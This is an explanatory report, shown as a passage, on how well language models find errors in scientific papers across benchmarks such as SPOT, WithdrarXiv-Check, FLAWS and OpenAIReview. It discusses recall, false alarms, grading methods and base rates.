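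In materials science, some of the false reports came from missing context. Ye and colleagues recommend an acid concentration of 0.006 to 0.016 M (moles per litre), and o3 flagged their experiments for using 0.2 M. But 0.2 M is the concentration before mixing, and the recommended range is for the final mixture. The paper doesn't spell out the calculation that connects them. In another report, o3 listed a missing comparison with earlier work on photocatalysis. The comparison was in the supplementary material, which o3 had not received.

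Gemini also found a real error in the same paper that was not on the list. The paper gives a surface area in square centimetres per gram where it almost certainly should be square metres, a factor of 10,000. Son and colleagues report seeing no other case of a model finding a real error outside the list, so they consider such cases highly unlikely.

Their own appendix casts doubt on this. One of the papers in it is Michael Simpson's *The scientific case against net zero* (2024), which argues that human emissions of carbon dioxide are negligible beside natural ones. The listed error is in a formula for the warming effect of carbon dioxide. Simpson used base-10 logarithms where the formula needs natural ones, so the predicted warming came out 2.3 times too small. o3 found this error. It also reported five other problems, and two of them go much deeper:

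- According to o3, Simpson calculates the temperature of the air from its pressure, density and molar mass, gets the measured temperature back, and treats this as evidence against the greenhouse effect. But those quantities are related in this way whatever warms the air, so the agreement is no evidence at all.
- o3 also objected that the paper confuses how long a single molecule of carbon dioxide stays in the air, which is a few years, with how long a raised concentration takes to fall, which is centuries.

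Both objections are standard in climate science, and both are right if o3 described the paper accurately. They also threaten the paper's main conclusion, whereas Son and colleagues judge that the logarithm error does not overturn it. Under SPOT's rule, o3 gets credit for finding the logarithm error, and the two objections count as false positives.

This is one unusual paper, and the expert checks of the other papers found many reports that were wrong, so we can't assume that most of o3's roughly 296 unmatched reports were good. But the true share of correct reports was probably higher than 6.1%, and nobody has measured it. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), people checked every report that a different AI tool made on 60 machine learning papers and confirmed 83.2% of them. The two figures are not comparable, because the tool and the papers differ from those in SPOT and a confirmed mistake could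 be minor. Still, the gap shows how much precision can depend on whether someone checks the reports or matches them to a list.

### Google's rerun on proof errors

When Son and colleagues submitted SPOT to ICLR 2026, they reported the same ten models with the same scores. Jayaram and colleagues later tested a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the benchmark's equation and proof errors in mathematics and computer science, a subset of 29 errors in 26 papers. With a single prompt, it found 16 errors (55.2%). PAT, which ran on the same model, found 26 errors (89.7%).

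In PAT, a first agent (a model with a set task) divides the paper into segments by theme, such as the theory or the experiments. Segments can overlap, and their pages need not be consecutive. The agent also decides how much computation each segment gets, with more for dense or difficult material. Review agents then each check one segment in depth, with the whole paper available for reference. A final agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and uses Google Search to catch invented references or theorems.

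A model that reads the whole paper on every run may keep focusing on the same sections and neglect others. The segments are meant to prevent this. The final agent is supposed to limit the false reports from repeated runs.

One of the 26 papers has the kind of error that the single prompt missed. *A missing theorem on dual spaces* (Blecher, 2024) is about Banach spaces, which are collections of vectors with a well-behaved notion of length. Each Banach space has a dual, the set of continuous linear functions on it. Some Banach spaces allow multiplication by complex numbers, and others only by real numbers. Blecher tried to prove that if a space's dual is complex, in a sense that preserves lengths, then the space must also be complex.

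The proof uses operator spaces, which give a size to every square matrix of vectors as well as to each vector. Jayaram and colleagues describe a false claim that matches Proposition 2.3 in the paper. The claim is, in effect, that if a map respects multiplication by real numbers, though perhaps not by complex ones, and never lengthens a vector, then it never enlarges a matrix of vectors either. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted this claim when it reviewed the paper from a single prompt. PAT constructed a counterexample.

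2×2 matrices are enough to build the counterexample, which Jayaram and colleagues don't print. Let the length of a pair of complex numbers (x, y) be |x| + |y|. The map sends (x, y) to x + ȳ, where ȳ is y with the sign of its imaginary part reversed, and it never increases length. Let A be the matrix with rows (½, −i/2) and (i/2, ½), and let Ā be A with the same sign reversal in every entry. Together they form one matrix of pairs, with the first number in each pair from A and the second from Ā.

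The size of this matrix of pairs is the largest size of sA + tĀ for complex numbers s and t with absolute value at most 1. That largest size is 1 because A and Ā are projections onto perpendicular directions. The map reverses the signs in Ā, which turns it back into A, so the result is A + A = 2A, which has size 2. The map therefore doubles the size of this matrix, even though it never lengthens a vector.

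Blecher's proof of the proposition is a few lines long. It tests the map with real-valued functions, which control a smaller, real version of the matrix sizes, and then states the result for the complex version. The error is local because a reader can point to the line where it happens. It is also fundamental because, according to Jayaram and colleagues, it invalidates the paper's main theorem. A model that only checks whether a claim sounds plausible will miss an error like this, because the claim resembles many true ones.

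Jayaram and colleagues print the original 21.1% from SPOT above their own two scores, which makes the progress since 2025 look larger than it was. They do warn against comparing the numbers directly, and attribute the rise to both newer models and their more lenient grader. (They describe the original grader as requiring exact keyword matches, which is not how Son and colleagues describe it.)

The two tests also cover different errors. o3's 21.1% is an average over all 91 errors, including 27 duplicated figures, none of which it found. On equations and proofs alone, o3 found about 34% in a single run and, according to the main text, 62.6% with four runs. The single-run 34% is therefore the fairer comparison for Gemini 3.1 Pro's 55.2%, and some of the remaining gap may come from the more lenient grader. The 55.2% is also uncertain because it is based on only 29 errors, which gives a 95% confidence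 interval of roughly 38% to 72%.

The evidence for PAT's advantage over the single prompt is stronger, because both used the same model, papers and grader. PAT found ten more of the 29 errors. The cause is less clear, because PAT also used much more computation, and running o3 four times had doubled its score on proofs without any segments or final agent. Running Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly, with the same total computation as PAT, would show how much PAT's design contributes.

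The models may also have had access to the answers. SPOT used recent papers so that the withdrawal notices would not be in models' training data, but a model released in 2026 could have been trained on both the notices and the benchmark itself. PAT's final agent can also search the web, where arXiv displays authors' reasons for withdrawing a paper. Jayaram and colleagues do not report checking for either problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 13 misses with the single prompt suggest that it had not simply memorised the answers, and a counterexample is hard to get from a short withdrawal notice.

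Jayaram and colleagues argue that if arXiv had run a single prompt on each submission, more than half of the errors in these papers would have been caught before the papers appeared. That assumes the authors would have recognised the correct report among the wrong ones. Jayaram and colleagues give no precision figures for the rerun, and some authors who tried PAT before submitting to conferences complained that it had marked correct proofs as wrong. All 26 papers contained a known error, so the test could not measure how often PAT would report a fatal flaw in a sound proof.

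## Withdrawn arXiv papers, and errors reported in ordinary papers

In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy built a larger test than SPOT from the same collection of withdrawn arXiv papers. More of its errors are probably fundamental, because the papers' authors withdrew all of them, while most of the errors in SPOT led only to a correction. The best model, again OpenAI's o3, found the stated error in about half of the papers. Like SPOT, the test includes no sound papers.

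### WithdrarXiv-Check

Gemini 2.5 Flash filtered the 6,018 papers withdrawn for critical errors down to the 2,190 whose authors' notes seemed to specify the error. Zhang and Abernethy then removed by hand duplicates, papers not in English, and errors undetectable from the manuscript, such as a bug in the code or a false result in a cited paper. They also dropped a group of notes that all reported a crucial sign error in equation 1, because arXiv seemed to have once supplied that sentence as a template. From the remaining 1,225 cases, they drew 245 at random as the test set, with 128 in mathematics, 70 in physics, 37 in computer science and 10 in all other fields.

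The prompt asked for up to five critical problems "that would invalidate the conclusions", each with a location and an explanation. It told the models to ignore typos and limitations the authors had properly acknowledged. The models had no web access, since they might otherwise have found the withdrawal notes online.

Two LLM judges, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compared each reported problem with the author's note. A paper counted as a hit only if both judges agreed that a reported problem was exactly the one in the note. The table shows the results of one run per paper, with costs at June 2025 prices.

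| Model | Hit rate from PDF | Hit rate from LaTeX source | Problems reported per PDF | Cost per PDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48.2% | 50.6% | 4.8 | $0.064 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 36.3% | 3.3 | $0.157 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4% | 34.7% | 3.8 | $0.033 |
| o4-mini | 38.0% | 38.8% | 4.7 | $0.038 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% | 24.1% | 1.6 | $0.159 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported no problems in 64.9% of the PDFs, while o3 nearly always filled all five slots. Claude's hit rate more than doubled when it received the LaTeX source, the text file used to produce the PDF, so it probably missed some errors because it had trouble reading PDFs.

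These scores show what models can find when someone asks them for fatal errors. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that neither SPOT nor WithdrarXiv-Check tests review systems, which have to produce a whole review. In Liu and Shah's pilot, GPT-4 praised a false theorem until they asked it to check the claims, which suggests that what a model is asked to do can affect whether it catches an error.

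### What a one-line withdrawal note can score

Some notes give only a location, such as "a crucial error in Lemma 2". If a model reports a fault in Lemma 2, nobody can tell from the note whether it is the fault the author meant. If the model reports that a later theorem fails, a judge may not realise that the theorem depends on Lemma 2. The judges did not have the paper when they scored hits, so they couldn't check. In one case, the note placed the error in equation 13, and a model had reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation. Gemini called it "extremely likely" that the two were the same.

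The score therefore depends heavily on the judge. o3's hit rate from PDFs would have been 80.4% with Gemini as the only judge and 50.2% with o3 judging its own reports. Because both judges had to agree, the final scores are close to those o3 alone would have given. o3 came first under either judge, so its first place is more reliable than its final hit rate of 48.2%.

Readers can also rarely tell from a withdrawal note how much of the paper the error invalidates. An author may withdraw a paper over a gap that takes a week to repair. As with SPOT, the filtering probably removed most framing flaws, since they are hard to state in a short note.

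Some of the papers date back to 2007, so the models' training data may include the notes. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) provides some evidence that this matters little. Three open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) received the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had attracted wide attention. They identified only 12% to 18% as retracted, and their reasons were usually wrong. Obscure preprints should be even harder for models to recall, though Thelwall did not test o3.

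Zhang and Abernethy also had the judges read each PDF and decide whether the reported problems were real. Both judges accepted 350 of o3's reports, or about 30%. o3 had hits on only 118 papers, so roughly 230 of the accepted reports described a problem other than the error in the author's note. Under SPOT's rule, which counts every unlisted error as false, o3's precision would have been about 10%. Neither figure is very reliable, because no person checked the reports and the judges often disagreed. Gemini accepted 55.0% of o3's reports on an average paper, and o3 accepted 36.9% of them.

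### Stronger models on corrected preprints

A newer test, MathErrataBench, records how serious each error is. It comes from *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The test covers 200 arXiv preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, with 717 known issues, most of which come from corrections the authors made in later versions.

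The severity grades depend on the repair each issue needs. A minor issue has a short, routine fix. A moderate one needs a new argument of limited size or a somewhat weaker claim. A serious one needs an essentially new proof, requires giving up much of the result, or has no known repair. Only 47 of the 717 issues are serious. Severity does not depend on whether the affected result is a main theorem, so a serious issue in a side result would not be fundamental.

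OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of all the issues and 45 of the 47 serious ones. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, found 51.5% of all issues and 42 of the serious ones. Gemini-3.8-Flash came last overall with 21.6%, but still found 25 of the serious ones. All 11 models found a larger share of the serious issues than of all issues. This is good evidence that LLM reviewers can find serious errors as well as small ones, at least in mathematics. However, some of the papers date from 2024 and 2025, so the models may have trained on corrected versions.

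The models were worse at finding errors in the surrounding text, such as a claim of faster convergence than the analysis proves. These errors are the closest in the benchmark to framing flaws. The average model found 35% of them, compared with 50% of the issues in formal results. The gap was much smaller for GPT-6 Astra, which found 74.0% of the errors in the text and 78.6% of the issues in formal results. However, the one serious issue that every model missed was a claim in the text.

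GPT-6 Astra had high recall, but it also reported about 15 issues per paper, while the other models reported 2 to 7. The benchmark didn't penalize extra reports because its designers knew their list of issues was incomplete. Across 200 papers, GPT-6 Astra made about 3,000 reports, of which about 45 matched a known serious issue. Many of the rest were real but smaller issues, and some may have been serious errors that the authors never corrected. If the reports were not ranked, a reader would have to go through about 67 of them for each known serious issue.

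### "Clear errors" in eight journals

Thelwall also gave the three open-weight models the full text of about 34,000 articles from eight journals published by MDPI. Thelwall asked them to answer yes or no to whether each article contained "clear errors in the design or application of its research methods", then to describe any errors and quote the relevant text, leaving out anything they were unsure about. The table gives the share of usable answers that were "yes".

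| Journal | DeepSeek R1 70B | GPT-OSS 120B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Humanities* | 58% | 58% | 97% |
| *Fractal and Fractional* | 64% | 89% | 99% |
| *Molecules* | 78% | 80% | 97% |
| *Social Sciences* | 81% | 91% | 99% |
| *Electronics* | 81% | 90% | 99% |
| *Agronomy* | 85% | 91% | 99% |
| *Sustainability* | 86% | 95% | 100% |
| *Healthcare* | 86% | 94% | 99% |

Across all eight journals, the answer was yes for 99% of articles with Gemma, 89% with GPT-OSS and 80% with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's output often didn't follow the required format, so its figures leave out about a quarter of the articles. Thelwall concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the journal. For *Humanities*, the Gemma and DeepSeek figures differed by 39 percentage points, so the two models did not apply the same standard.

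The prompt probably contributed too. Thelwall asked the models about errors in the methods but not whether those errors affected the conclusion, so a model could answer yes because of a small slip. Thelwall looked at 30 of the articles and found that some of the reported errors were not errors and others were real but minor, such as a missing decimal point or "increasing" in place of "decreasing". In two articles the claims were plausible but too complex to settle. Thelwall tried only one wording, so the study can't show how much a different prompt would have helped. The models in the study are also much weaker than the best ones available by late 2026.

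Stronger models make fewer false claims, and a detailed prompt can reduce false claims for one model but increase them for another. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 reviewers on recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, without adding errors. For most reviewers, fewer than 10% of the reported problems were clearly false. In astrophysics, replacing a one-sentence request for a referee report with 978 lines of instructions lowered GPT-5.5's share of false claims from 8.7% to 3.4%, but raised Claude Opus 4.7's from 1.0% to 5.2%.

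Reports about mathematics were much less reliable. Excluding the two weakest reviewers, 30% of mathematical reports in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were false, compared with 3% of general comments. The program that classified mathematical reports as true or false was also a component of one of the reviewers being compared, so the 30% and 67% figures need an independent check. If they are right, the reports that could most easily discredit a theoretical paper are also the most likely to be wrong.

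### How many confirmed errors affected a main result

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues used GPT-5 to check 2,500 published machine learning papers for objective mistakes. One copy of the model looked for mistakes, and a second removed false alarms and marked the mistakes that seemed substantive. The checker reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, with an average of 4.66 per paper. It reported a substantive mistake in 23.8% of papers from ICLR, 30.8% from NeurIPS and 36.0% from the journal TMLR.

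People checked the 316 reports on 60 of these papers, confirmed 263 as real mistakes, and rated 86 of those as substantive. GPT-5, the checker, had marked 76 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive. The two groups shared 62 mistakes, which is 82% of those GPT-5 marked and 72% of those people did, so GPT-5 ranked the mistakes fairly well. But all 60 papers were chosen because the checker had reported a substantive mistake in them, so among ordinary papers the substantive share of confirmed mistakes is probably below the 33% found here.

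"Substantive" is also much broader than "fundamental". It includes anything that could change some of the results, alter how readers interpret them, or cause confusion that isn't obvious. One paper said a dataset had 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million. That error counted as substantive because it could mislead readers, though the paper's conclusions might well still hold.

Another substantive mistake did overturn a theorem. The paper claimed that its method for turning a graph (a set of points joined by links) into a numerical summary never gives two different graphs the same summary, as long as each step gives different outputs for different inputs. A reviewer built a counterexample from two graphs, each with two unconnected points. The points carry the numbers 0 and 2 in the first graph, and 1 and 3 in the second. If one step swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, the first graph then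 has 1 and 3, and the second has 0 and 2. The summary pools the numbers from before and after the step, so both graphs get 0, 1, 2 and 3.

In a third paper, one wrong step in a probability argument invalidated three of the four main theoretical results. Bianchi and colleagues do not count how many of the 86 mistakes were this serious, but they say most of the mistakes they found do not overturn the main conclusions.

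False alarms can also look fundamental. One paper proved that its estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. The software that converted the PDF lost the square root sign, so the checker reported that the rate was wrong. A person with the PDF can dismiss this in a minute, but an automatic ranking might put it at the top.

### Counterexamples to main theorems

Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, gives figures for main results only in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). Gehrunger and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of arXiv papers and search for explicit counterexamples, then had each counterexample verified and graded. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

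| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 39 (5.95%) | 2 (1.46%) |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 200 (30.49%) | 22 (16.06%) |
| Edge: a literal gap, though the intended meaning is clear | 183 (27.9%) | 30 (21.9%) |
| No counterexample | 234 (35.67%) | 83 (60.58%) |

A counterexample is much easier to verify than a general complaint about a proof, so these figures should contain few false alarms. But the method cannot detect a broken proof of a true theorem, or a true theorem that is useless for the paper's stated purpose.

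Gehrunger thinks the later papers had fewer errors because some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Another possibility is that more of the later papers contain AI-written arguments, in which a model may miss more mistakes. The later figure for major errors is based on only two papers, so the true rate could be several times higher.

### What the base rates imply

In the earlier group, 422 papers had a counterexample to a main theorem, and 39 of those had a major problem. A reviewer could find all of these problems and make no false reports, yet present them all as errors in a main theorem without ranking them. If an editor then rejected every flagged paper, 9% of the rejected papers would have a major problem. The other 91% would have a statement that the authors could easily fix.

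A reviewer that does label errors as major will sometimes be wrong, and this matters more when major errors are rare. Let b be the share of papers with a major error, s the share of those papers that the reviewer flags, and f the share of all other papers that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged papers that really have a major error is then

sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

If b is 6%, as in the earlier group, and a reviewer flags 90% of the papers with a major error and 10% of the others, only 36% of its flags are right. If it flags only 2% of the others, this rises to 74%. If it flags 90% of the others, as the weaker models roughly did with the MDPI articles, 6% of its flags are right, which is no better than picking papers at random. If authors fix their errors before submission and b falls to 1.46%, a reviewer that flags 10% of the papers without a major error will have only 12% of its flags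 right.

WithdrarXiv-Check can be used to estimate s but not f, because all of its papers have errors. The low false-alarm rates that Zubeldia and colleagues report are not estimates of f either, because they are the share of comments that are false, whereas f is the share of papers wrongly flagged as having a major error. For example, a reviewer could make seven true comments on a sound paper and call one of them fatal, which would wrongly flag the paper without adding a false comment.

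*What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. Jin ran four public review systems, based on Claude Opus or GPT-4o, on 48 papers about AI safety, half of which had been accepted. Most of the systems treated 25% to 55% of their concerns about accepted papers as decisive reasons to reject. The Stanford team's 2023 prompt, now run with Claude Opus, matched 44% of the official concerns about rejected papers but treated 49% of its own concerns about accepted papers as decisive. That prompt asks for reasons to reject, which may partly explain this. Jin assumes that accepted papers have no decisive flaws, but a committee can miss one. For most of the systems, a separate model also had to infer from the wording which concerns were decisive.

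This is much worse than GPT-5's ranking in *To Err Is Human*. GPT-5 had a written definition of a substantive mistake and dealt only with objective errors, while Jin's systems wrote full reviews, in which a request for another experiment can sound like grounds for rejection.

A review can score well on ranking even if it lists the fatal flaw far down. *PRISM* (Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues, 2026) gives a critical flaw a weight of 2 and a minor one a weight of 1, divides each weight by log₂(position + 1), and compares the total with that of the best possible order. A review that lists nine minor flaws and then a critical one scores 0.87 out of 1.

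## Errors planted in sound papers: strong models against cheap ones

Withdrawal notes rarely show how much of a paper an error invalidates, but researchers who plant an error can choose which claims to target. FLAWS, which Xi and colleagues released in November 2025, consists of 713 altered machine learning papers, each with one error meant to undermine a key claim. Models have to rank their guesses, so the benchmark also tests whether they put the planted error near the top.

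### How FLAWS plants an error

Xi and colleagues started with 623 ICML 2025 papers that first appeared online after January 2025, which made it less likely that models had trained on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 separately listed the papers' main claims and, for each claim, rewrote one or more passages to introduce a conceptual mistake that would undermine it. The researchers prompted them for realistic mistakes that would take graduate-level knowledge to notice but that a reader could detect from the paper alone.

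| Step | Errors left, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Errors left, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes errors | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Model removes invalid errors | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| Model removes errors it judges too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Program removes edits that don't fit the original text | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| Model removes errors it can find itself | 1,560 | 632 |
| Program removes papers that no longer compile | 1,287 | 468 |
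| Random choice of one error per paper | 448 | 265 |

Two of these steps remove easy errors. In one, the model discarded errors that it expected an LLM reviewer to find more than about 20% of the time. In the other, Xi and colleagues gave the altered paper to a fresh copy of the model, told it that someone had broken a claim, and dropped any error it found. FLAWS therefore includes only errors that a strong model has already missed once, so low scores on it are partly a result of the design.

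People checked 59 errors from each model and judged 53 of Gemini's and 57 of GPT-5's to be valid. The others mostly restated an assumption or limitation that the paper already had.

One of the altered papers studies groups of reviewers who cheat by bidding to review each other's submissions. It reports that such groups can get up to 30% of the assignments they want without any detection program flagging them. In the original, a reviewer's score for a paper is T/2, where T measures from 0 to 1 how well the reviewer's expertise fits the paper, and a bid doubles the score. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the rule so that a bid adds only 0.1. If T is 0.52, the average in one of the paper's datasets, a bid originally raised the score from 0.26 to 0.52, more than anyone could score without bidding. Under the altered rule, the bid raises it only to 0.36, and anyone with T above 0.72 scores higher without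 bidding. Such weak bids could hardly produce the success rate in the paper.

If the paper had really used the altered rule, its main result would lose its support. But the rule is not wrong in itself, because a team could have chosen it and reported the resulting success rate. A reader can only suspect, from the size of the effect, that the results came from a different rule.

### Finding the passage and finding the fault

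Each model received the PDF and was asked for up to ten passages with the most serious errors, starting with the worst. Xi and colleagues counted an error as found if one of these passages matched a passage on their list, as judged by either a word-by-word comparison or an LLM. They did not grade the model's explanation, so the score measures localisation, and a model can get credit for pointing to the right place without knowing what is wrong there. SPOT's scoring was stricter because the model also had to describe the right error.

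The list also includes passages that depend on the error. For the bidding paper, it includes the sentences that announce the 30% result, so a model that quoted one of them for an unrelated reason would have scored a hit. (Grok 4 earned its hit on this paper by quoting the altered formula, sixth on its list. Gemini 2.5 Pro quoted four other passages and missed the error.)

| Model | Found with 1 guess | With 3 guesses | With 10 guesses | Average guesses made |
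|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 3.8 |

GPT-5 scored highest, but much of its lead came from making more guesses. When each model was limited to three guesses, the best and worst were less than 7 points apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually stopped after about four guesses, so it gained little from being allowed ten. No model ranked its guesses well. Even GPT-5 put the planted error first in only 9% of papers, although some of the problems it ranked higher may have been real flaws in the original papers.

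GPT-5 also found 30.9% of the errors it had planted, even though another copy of GPT-5 had found none of them during filtering. The final scoring was slightly more lenient, which may explain part of this. The result also fits the evidence from SPOT that a model catches different errors on different runs.

### Six models, with and without a review system

In June 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared two strong models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with four cheap ones. Each model reviewed the papers zero-shot and as part of OpenAIReview, an open-source review system. OpenAIReview comes from a lab at the University of Chicago, where most of the benchmark's authors work, and not from OpenAI.

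The full benchmark has 74 preprints from eight fields, ranging from econometrics to genomics. Because the strong models were expensive to run, the main results cover only 24 papers, three from each field. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 filtered out typos and harmless edits. This left 3,365 errors, with a median of 46 per paper. Different types of error went into separate copies of each paper. One author checked a sample of 40 errors and judged 33 to be valid.

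An error counted as found only if a comment quoted the altered text and an LLM judge agreed that the comment's explanation described the same error. The test therefore requires more understanding than FLAWS does.

| Model | Zero-shot | In OpenAIReview | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | 71.6% | 11.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 68.1% | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.0% | 55.8% | 24.8 |
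| Grok-4.1-Fast | 31.4% | 52.6% | 21.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 45.4% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.7% | 33.0% | 18.3 |

With a single prompt, the strong models found nearly twice as many errors as the best cheap ones. OpenAIReview narrowed the gap because it helped every cheap model more than it helped either strong one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with OpenAIReview did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 without it (55.8% and 54.3%, a difference well within the margin of error), but still found fewer errors than GPT-5.5 did with a single prompt.

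A cheap model in a review system can therefore replace some strong models, possibly at no extra cost. On a separate set of conference papers, reviews by strong models cost about 18 cents each zero-shot and $1.20 each in OpenAIReview. Reviews by cheap models averaged about 11 cents across three methods, including OpenAIReview.

All six models ran with reasoning mode off. OpenAI's o4-mini did better on SPOT the longer it reasoned, so these models might have scored higher with reasoning on. Reasoning could also change the gap between strong and cheap models if it helps one group more.

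A review system does not always help. Nguyen and colleagues also tested two others, an open-source system called coarse and the commercial Reviewer3. Their best results were 20.7% and 26.5%, and most of the models scored higher than both with a single prompt. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the two systems scored low because they report only the five to ten problems they rank highest. A system designed to leave out minor errors would lose points on this test.

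### How the running summary helps

OpenAIReview works through a paper in order:

1. It splits the text into passages of up to about 8,000 characters.
2. The model checks one passage at a time. It also sees the five passages before it, the two after it, and a running summary of the paper so far.
3. A separate call to the model updates the summary with any new notation, definitions, equations, theorems, assumptions and claims. The summary can grow to a tenth of the paper's length, or to 4,000 tokens if that is more.
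4. A final call merges duplicate comments.

Suppose a paper assumes on page 3 that its measurements are independent, and a proof on page 25 needs them to be correlated. The model checking page 25 no longer sees page 3, but the assumption is still in the summary. The summary can also mislead the model. An altered definition early in the paper enters the summary as fact, and the model may then object to a later, correct passage. The benchmark gives no credit for this objection because the objection quotes the later passage instead of the altered definition.

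The next table shows GPT-5.5's results by type of error, with examples that Nguyen and colleagues loosely adapted from their benchmark.

| Type of error | Example | Zero-shot | In OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local maths edit | A plus sign becomes a minus sign | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| False claim | A higher prediction error means a better model | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning in a proof | The proof covers x > 0 and concludes for all x | 60.0% | 70.0% |
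| Experimental error | A p-value of 0.20 is strong evidence of an effect | 67.0% | 85.2% |

The system barely helped with local maths edits, which a reader can often catch within a single equation. It helped much more with the other three types, where an error may conflict with something elsewhere in the paper. In their introduction, Nguyen and colleagues use faulty reasoning as the main example, citing a rise from 36.8% to 68.4%. Their detailed results for GPT-5.5 show a smaller rise for reasoning errors, from 60.0% to 70.0%, and larger gains on experimental errors and false claims. The sample of reasoning errors was probably tiny, since 36.8% and 68.4% match 7 and 13 out of 19. It is therefore unclear which type gained most.

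The running summary may not be the only reason for these gains, because OpenAIReview also reads every passage closely and writes many more comments. On the conference papers, GPT-5.5 made about 19 comments per paper in the system, while its zero-shot reviews averaged about 7 on the weaker papers. *PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar system with and without a shared memory of the whole paper, which the model uses while it checks each section. Without the memory, the system found fewer errors, especially those that a reader can see only by comparing sections. This supports Nguyen and colleagues' explanation.

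Reading a paper in pieces may also cause a model to miss errors. On the three mathematics papers, GPT-5.5 found 79.3% of the errors with a single prompt and 62.1% in OpenAIReview. Three papers are too few to establish a pattern, but a long proof may be easier to follow in one piece.

GPT-5.5 did worst on the most local errors, but this is limited evidence against the view that LLM reviewers notice details and miss deeper problems, because many of the errors in the other categories are not deep. A reviewer needs only a basic statistics course to know that a p-value of 0.20 is weak evidence, and few authors would write the opposite. Finding 85.2% of such errors doesn't show that GPT-5.5 could find a real flaw in an experiment's design.

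OpenAIReview's instructions also steer the model away from framing flaws. They list eight things to check in each passage, such as wrong formulas, inconsistent notation and overstated claims, but not whether the study can answer its research question. The system writes a paragraph of overall feedback, but only from the first 8,000 characters of the paper.

### Longer reviews and missing information

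Stronger models do not always find more errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, in categories such as statistics, causal inference and whether a measure captures what it should. Leading models found nearly all the errors in the first version of the test. Litvak then made it harder, partly by deleting information instead of changing it. For example, Litvak removed a statistical transformation that one paper's meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) required, and a sentence from another paper explaining how the team had calculated its main outcome.

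| System | Errors caught | Comments made | Comments per error caught | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | 7.0 | $0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 5.9 | $0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | 5.3 | $0.25 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 5.4 | about $50 |
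| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 | 5.0 | $0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 | $0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | 5.6 | $0.004 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 | subscription |

Claude Opus 4.8 caught fewer errors than the older Opus 4.6 and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6. Reasoning seemed to help GPT-5.5 but not GPT-5.4. Litvak warns that gaps of a few errors mean little in such a small test, so these comparisons are inconclusive.

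The number of comments predicts the results much better. Ranking the systems by number of comments gives the same order as ranking them by errors caught, except that the top two swap places. Opus 4.8 may therefore have been more selective rather than less able. It made 4.4 comments for each planted error it caught, while GPT-5.5 without reasoning made 10.7. Nobody checked the other comments, and some may have been right, because the original papers had flaws of their own. If every system had been limited to the same number of comments, as in FLAWS, the ranking might have been quite different.

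Making more comments is not enough by itself, though. In OpenAIReview, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Opus 4.7 both made about 13 comments per conference paper, but Flash-Lite found 33.0% of the planted errors and Opus 68.1%. Grok-4.1-Fast made only four or five comments per paper and still found 52.6%. (The comment counts come from different papers than the error scores.)

All the systems missed the same seven of Litvak's errors, and all seven were deletions. A deletion leaves no wrong sentence to quote, so a reviewer has to know what such a paper should contain and notice what is missing. One paper, for example, lost its statements that the team had registered its plans in advance and had reported every measure and exclusion. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the team tried many analyses and published the one that worked.

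Many sound papers lack such statements, and a routine request for them could count as a surface comment. But if a team has hidden its failed analyses, the flaw may be fundamental, and the missing statement may be the only sign of it in the paper. Litvak doesn't report how many of the 100 errors were deletions, so the share of deletions the systems missed is unknown.

### Pooling several models

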